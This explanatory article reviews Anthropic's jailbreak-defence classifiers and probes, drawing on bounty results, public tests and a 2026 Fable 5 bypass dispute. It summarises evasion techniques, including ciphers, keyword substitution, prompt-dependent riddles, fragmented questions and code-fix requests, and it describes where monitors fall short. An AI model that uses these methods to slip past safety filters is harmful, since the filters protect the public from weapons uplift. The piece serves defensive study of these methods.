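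Both prototype classifiers were modified copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model they guarded. This is close to the "safety-capability parity" that Wei and colleagues had called for. If Claude could write in a form of leetspeak, the classifiers at least started with the ability to read it.

### What the hired attackers found

Anthropic tested the prototype through HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay people to find security flaws. It invited 405 people, and an estimated 183 of them actively participated, spending roughly 4,700 hours between them over two months. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that would get answers to ten forbidden questions. An answer counted if it contained at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

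The attackers submitted 113 reports. None contained answers to all ten questions, and nine contained answers to more than six. When Sharma and colleagues counted only answers as detailed as the unguarded model's, no report had more than five, and the most successful attacker had six across all their reports.

One reported jailbreak had seemed to succeed completely, but it exploited a bug in the surrounding software that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer.

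Participants tried encodings, among many other methods, but in the best reports they mostly reworded questions to sound innocent or got very long answers that picked up points from the automatic grader. Sharma and colleagues say that the "God-Mode" jailbreak, which works on models without such classifiers, was notably absent from the successful attacks.

This is encouraging evidence, but it doesn't show that the output classifier could read leetspeak. The input classifier may have recognised the jailbreak and blocked it before Claude wrote anything. A comparison on a random tenth of the attackers' prompts suggests that the input classifier did most of the work:

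| Safeguards in place | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | about 16% |
| Safety training | about 14% |
| Safety training and input classifier | 2% |
| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

The success rate was low even without safeguards, probably because many participants had changed the questions so much that the answers no longer met the grader's criteria. Sharma and colleagues don't give a figure for the output classifier without the input classifier, which would be the most informative figure about coded answers.

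The prototype was also far too strict to use. It would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. A filter that refuses this much will block many jailbreaks even if it can't tell them apart from harmless requests.

Even partial protection could matter for a long project. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a 50-step process in which every step has to work. They assume a user has a 95% chance of completing each step with a fully detailed answer and a 50% chance with a half-detailed one. Without safeguards, the chance of finishing is 0.95^50, or about 8%. If the safeguards allow full detail on 60% of steps and half the detail on the rest, the average chance per step is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77, and the chance of finishing is 0.77^50, or about 2 in a million. The calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that the user can't correct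 mistakes, so it probably exaggerates the safeguards' benefit. But it explains why Anthropic was more worried about one jailbreak that answers everything than about many that each answer a question or two.

### A version that could be deployed

For the next version, Anthropic wrote many more rules describing harmless content, adjusted the thresholds and built the classifiers from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku. Using Haiku reduced the computation needed, but it left the classifiers less evenly matched with the model they guarded, a later Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

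Sharma and colleagues tested the classifiers on about 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons, some of which used ciphers. If an answer was in Base64 or another disguise, a language model converted it to plain English before grading, so coded answers could count as successes. With safety training alone, 86% of the attempts succeeded, and Anthropic puts the figure at 4.4% with the classifiers. The refusal rate on ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Running the classifiers increased the computation required by 23.7%.

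Training on more kinds of altered text generally made the classifiers more robust. Unexpectedly, the output classifier did better on jailbreaks whose techniques were missing from its training data than on those whose techniques were included. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar jailbreaks tended to make Claude's answers worse, and that the poor answers looked suspicious. This fits Glukhov and colleagues' point about codes that produce obvious gibberish. A disguise that leaves the model writing well is therefore likely to be more dangerous than a stranger one.

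The output classifier let something harmful through before stopping the answer in only 1.17% of the attempts, whereas DeepSeek's filter often withdrew an answer that was almost complete.

### The public test

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic invited anyone to attack a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The challenge had eight levels, each a question about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it and had more than 300,000 exchanges with the system.

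Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days. Four participants did so in the last two days, and Anthropic judged that one of them, a team of two people, had used a universal jailbreak. Anthropic classed another as borderline because the attacker had to supply parts of the answer. On 9 February, before the test ended, The Decoder (2025) reported that someone had passed every level but no universal jailbreak had emerged.

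Attackers had found no universal jailbreak against the prototype in two months. The public test used a less strict filter, but the questions, the prizes and the number of participants also changed, so the filter may not explain all of the difference. Anthropic says the public test was easier than a real attack because an automatic grader quickly told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, and because the company left the classifiers unchanged all week instead of fixing weaknesses as they appeared.

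Pliny did not compete for the $30,000 bounty that Anthropic offered during the test, according to the show notes for a later interview on the podcast Latent Space. The notes also mention interface bugs, faulty judging, changing success criteria and a demand that the data be made public. Anthropic acknowledges that its grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions, but calculates that rerunning it would have changed only 0.26% of all outcomes. A few of the affected answers would have passed if the grader had first decoded their disguised text more fully.

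Anthropic lists "various ciphers and encodings to circumvent the output classifier" among the most successful attack strategies, so training on altered text had not fully prevented such attacks. Anthropic doesn't mention leetspeak or say how often each strategy worked or whether the universal jailbreak used a cipher.

Replacing harmful keywords with innocent ones also made the list. This is the teapot trick, which the input classifier was supposed to catch.

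## Filters that read the answer with the question, 2025 to 2026

Anthropic's classifiers remained vulnerable to keyword replacement after the public test of February 2025. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, published in January 2026, Sharma and colleagues describe further attacks on the 2025 design, which had one classifier for the prompt and another for the answer. Attackers got Claude to replace the names of sensitive chemicals with innocent words, or to answer in metaphors and riddles that made sense only when read with the prompt. Sharma and colleagues call this output obfuscation, a term that also covers encodings such as Base64, which a reader can decode without the prompt.

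Other attackers got past the input classifier by breaking a forbidden question into fragments and scattering them through harmless material, leaving the model to put them back together. No part of the system examined the prompt and the answer together.

### Checking the answer beside the prompt

An exchange classifier first checks the prompt by itself, as an input classifier does. If the prompt passes, the main model starts writing, and the exchange classifier scores the answer a batch of tokens at a time, with the whole conversation as context. The system stops the answer if the score gets too high. The classifier stores its computations on the prompt and reuses them for each new batch.

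With a code like the teapot one, the classifier already has the key when it reaches the coded sentence, so the 2023 impossibility theorem doesn't apply. The classifier still has to be capable enough to use the key.

Fragmented questions also become easier to catch once the model starts to answer. Sharma and colleagues found that the model often reassembled the fragments into something like a cipher, and the input classifiers had already learned to block ciphers. The researchers therefore needed no new training method. They replaced both older classifiers with their standard input classifier, a modified Claude 3.5 Haiku, applied to whole exchanges.

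The new system used about 50% more computation than the older pair of classifiers. Its model was larger than the older output classifier and received the prompt as well as the answer, and either change could have improved detection.

### Saving the expensive check for suspicious exchanges

The next version reduced computation by using two exchange classifiers in a cascade. A small one screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a larger one, which makes the decision. A false alarm from the small classifier adds some computation but doesn't block anyone, so the developers could set its threshold low.

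The first classifier was about a third of the size of the second and escalated about 10% of traffic to it. If the larger classifier uses 1 unit of computation per exchange, the cascade uses an average of 1/3 + 0.1 × 1, or about 0.43 units, and the first stage accounts for 77% of that. The cascade used 5.4 times less computation than the original exchange classifier. Most of that saving came from replacing the original with a newer classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, which cut computation by a factor of 3 even without a first stage. The cascade contributed the remaining factor of about 1.8.

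The larger classifier never checks an exchange that the smaller one passes. This could be a risk with coded text, which smaller models are generally worse at reading. Sharma and colleagues set the first threshold so that it caught the vast majority of attacks in their internal test data, but a new code might still get past it.

### Using the model's own activations

The final version replaced the small classifier with a linear probe, which doesn't process the text at all. As a language model handles each token, it computes thousands of numbers, called activations, in each of its layers. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight learned in training and adds up the results:

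logit = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

Here the a's are activations, the w's are weights and b is a constant. The formula 1 / (1 + e^(−logit)) turns the logit into a probability that the exchange is harmful. A logit of 0 means 50%, and higher logits mean a higher probability.

The probe adds very little computation because it uses activations the main model has already computed. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations in each, it needs 2 × 46 × 4,096 operations per token, or about 377,000, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

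Probes are a promising defence against coded answers because the main model has to represent what it is saying to encode it. A probe may detect that meaning in the model's activations even when a text classifier can't find it in the answer. Sharma and colleagues didn't test coded answers separately from other kinds of attack.

Training the probe was harder than running it, because each training example had one label for the whole exchange, but the probe has to score every token. Suppose one answer is "The raffle winner is Ann", which is forbidden, and another is "The raffle winner is a secret". The first four words are harmless in both, but ordinary training would push the probe towards scoring them 50%, because half the examples that start this way are harmful.

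Sharma and colleagues made two changes. They averaged the logits over 16 consecutive tokens, so that one odd token could not trigger an alarm. They also weighted each position in proportion to e^z, where z is its averaged logit. If one position has a logit of 3 and another has −3, the first gets more than 99% of the weight. Training therefore barely penalizes the probe for treating the opening of a harmful answer as harmless, but heavily penalizes a confident false alarm in a harmless answer. This worked better than the method they had used to train the 2025 classifiers.

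They tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers whose work they had not used in training. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded, slightly more than against the classifier built from Haiku 4.5 but fewer than against the smaller text classifier. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests. It tended to make different mistakes from the text classifiers, so adding it to one of them helped more than combining two text classifiers.

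In the final system, the probe monitors every exchange and escalates about 5.5% of traffic to the Haiku 4.5 classifier. The system then combines their logits:

final logit = 0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit

Suppose the probe estimates the chance of harm at 90% and the classifier estimates it at 20%. Their logits are 2.20 and −1.39, so the final logit is 0.55 × 2.20 − 0.45 × 1.39 = 0.58, or 64%. If the classifier's estimate were 1%, the final figure would be about 30%. A text classifier that can't decode an answer might well score it as harmless, and this formula lets a high probe score sometimes outweigh that.

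### How much safer the newer systems were

Anthropic paid people to attack each system, with top rewards of $25,000 to $35,000. Attackers had to find one method that would get answers to eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues counted a method as a serious vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

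| System | Serious vulnerabilities | Per thousand attempts | Computation (2025 design = 100) | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.01871 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 0.00885 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 in 569,000 | 0.00878 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 1 in 198,000 | 0.00505 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

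The reduction in computation is large and clear. The final system refuses only one ordinary request in 2,000, though the cascade refuses somewhat fewer.

The security gains are much less certain because the attackers found so few vulnerabilities. The exchange classifier's vulnerability rate was less than half the older pair's, but that is based on 2 vulnerabilities against 13. The exchange classifier received about a quarter of the two systems' combined attempts, so if both had been equally weak, it would still have had two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities about 25% of the time. The same calculation for the final system and the older pair gives about 15%.

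The evidence is stronger when the three newer systems, which all check the answer with its prompt, are pooled. Attackers found 8 vulnerabilities in them in 993,000 attempts. If these systems were no better than the older pair, a result at least this good would occur a little under 5% of the time. This probably overstates the evidence, because the calculation treats attempts as independent, and one skilled attacker may make thousands of related attempts and find several vulnerabilities.

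The tests also used different models. The older pair guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, the exchange classifier and the cascade guarded Claude Opus 4, and the final system guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sharma and colleagues don't think this mattered much, since their earlier work suggested that a system's robustness depends mainly on its classifiers. Before testing the last two systems, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants the old questions with their grading criteria. It raised the rewards for universal jailbreaks and lowered them for methods that answered fewer questions. These changes may have given participants better guidance and less reason to report partial successes, and the effect on the count is unclear.

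Results for universal jailbreaks show the same pattern but involve even fewer cases. Attackers found four methods that got at least half the detail on all eight questions past the older pair, after an average of 27 hours' work by their own estimates. They found one such method against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours, and none against the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours.

Paid participants' failure to break a filter does little to guarantee that others will fail too. None of them got fully detailed answers to all eight questions from the cascade, but experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for it. Sharma and colleagues say this took substantial effort and automated tools, both of which a determined attacker could have.

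### What the disguise does to the answer

A jailbreak can get past every filter and still produce a poor answer. To measure how much jailbreaks reduce a model's capability, Sharma and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult four-choice science questions, and let it reason before answering. It got 74.2% right under normal conditions, 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another.

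Since guessing would score 25%, the first attack left Opus 4 with about 15% of its advantage over chance, and the second left it with about half. Errors at these rates would seriously hinder a long technical process.

The altered output may not have caused all of the loss in accuracy, because both attacks also broke up the question. Opus 4 had to reassemble it, solve it and disguise the answer, and no test measured each step separately. Neither attack used a disguise that depended on the prompt, so the results don't show how much a riddle or a set of code words would reduce accuracy. The gap between the two attacks suggests that someone could design a third with a smaller loss. *Trojan-Speak* (Sel, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that an attacker who can fine-tune a model (train it further on new data) can keep the loss below 5%, but also that activation probes substantially improved the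 defence.

### An independent test of probes

Some evidence from outside Anthropic suggests that asking for a coded answer doesn't defeat a probe. Das and Fioretto (2026), in *NeuroFilter*, tested a probe on Qwen 2.5 32B, an open model set up as an assistant with access to a patient's records. The assistant was allowed to tell an insurance agent about the patient's latest hospital visit but not about the rest of their medical history. The probe had to detect prompts that sought forbidden details.

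Das and Fioretto then added an instruction to reply in a Caesar cipher. The probe remained highly accurate in all but the earliest layers, though its scores for harmful and harmless prompts were slightly closer together.

In this test, the probe used activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and the request was in plain English, so the probe never had to interpret coded text. The result suggests that asking for a coded answer doesn't hide the purpose of a readable request. It doesn't show that a probe could detect a harmful coded answer when the request seemed innocent or was itself coded.

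Probes may also need separate training for each subject. When Das and Fioretto trained one on general jailbreaks and tested it on the insurance task, its accuracy never exceeded 65% in any layer, compared with about 50% for guessing. Accuracy also fell in most layers when they took probes trained on the base version of a smaller Qwen model and used them on the version fine-tuned to follow instructions. They recommend retraining probes after any fine-tuning. A company that lets customers fine-tune its models would have to do this for each customised version.

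### Claude Fable 5 and a bypass in plain English

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5 but much stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes classifiers that look for potentially harmful requests and answers about cybersecurity. It doesn't say whether they follow the design that Sharma and colleagues published in January. When the classifiers block a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead.

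Pliny the Liberator soon claimed to have "liberated" Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Pliny posted screenshots and said that prompting with multiple agents had produced useful information on subjects including cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. Anthropic replied that this was not a jailbreak of its safety systems. It said Pliny had coaxed the model past its own refusals, which does not disable the separate classifiers.

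If Anthropic is right, Pliny got past Fable 5's safety training but not its filters. Anthropic also told SecurityWeek that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5, and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. The classifiers can block a request and send it to Opus 4.8, which could explain the answers from another model, but Anthropic doesn't say this happened. Neither the screenshots nor Anthropic's review of its own product is enough to establish whether Pliny got past the filters.

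On 12 June the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both for everyone. The company said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak.

The evidence came from researchers at Amazon, whose method relied on a three-word request in ordinary English, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic had asked Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, to review the researchers' report. Moussouris told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying for the review (quoted in Willison, 2026).

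Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* gives Moussouris's account of how the researchers asked Fable 5 to review code with known or deliberately planted flaws for security issues. Fable 5 refused, but it fixed the code when they asked it to. The researchers then turned the results into scripts for testing the fixes, which took several manual steps. Anthropic says that in one case the model produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. These descriptions may overlap, since one way to test a fix is to try the attack it should prevent.

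The exchange involved no encoding, so better decoding would not have helped. A filter with the full exchange in readable English would still have had to determine whether a request to repair code was also a way to find weaknesses in it, as such requests often are. Moussouris argued that Anthropic couldn't remove this ability without making the model worse at defence.

Anthropic considered the bypass minor. It had set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin, and it said the Amazon method had only got requests within that margin past the classifiers. It also reported that every other model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

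0DIN, which makes a scanner for testing models against known jailbreaks, instead names Pliny's viral jailbreak as the immediate cause of the suspension. The accounts from Anthropic and Moussouris are better evidence on this point, because both had seen the Amazon report. 0DIN's tests are more useful for measuring progress. It found 130 working jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.7, 91 for Opus 4.8 and 11 for Fable 5. The suspension cut short the Fable 5 test, so 11 is a minimum. These totals don't by themselves show how well Fable 5 handles coded answers.

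The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the Amazon method more than 99% of the time, and that government researchers who tested the old and new safeguards found both extraordinarily strong. The company also says nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 at that point. The new classifier blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, much as Moussouris had predicted.
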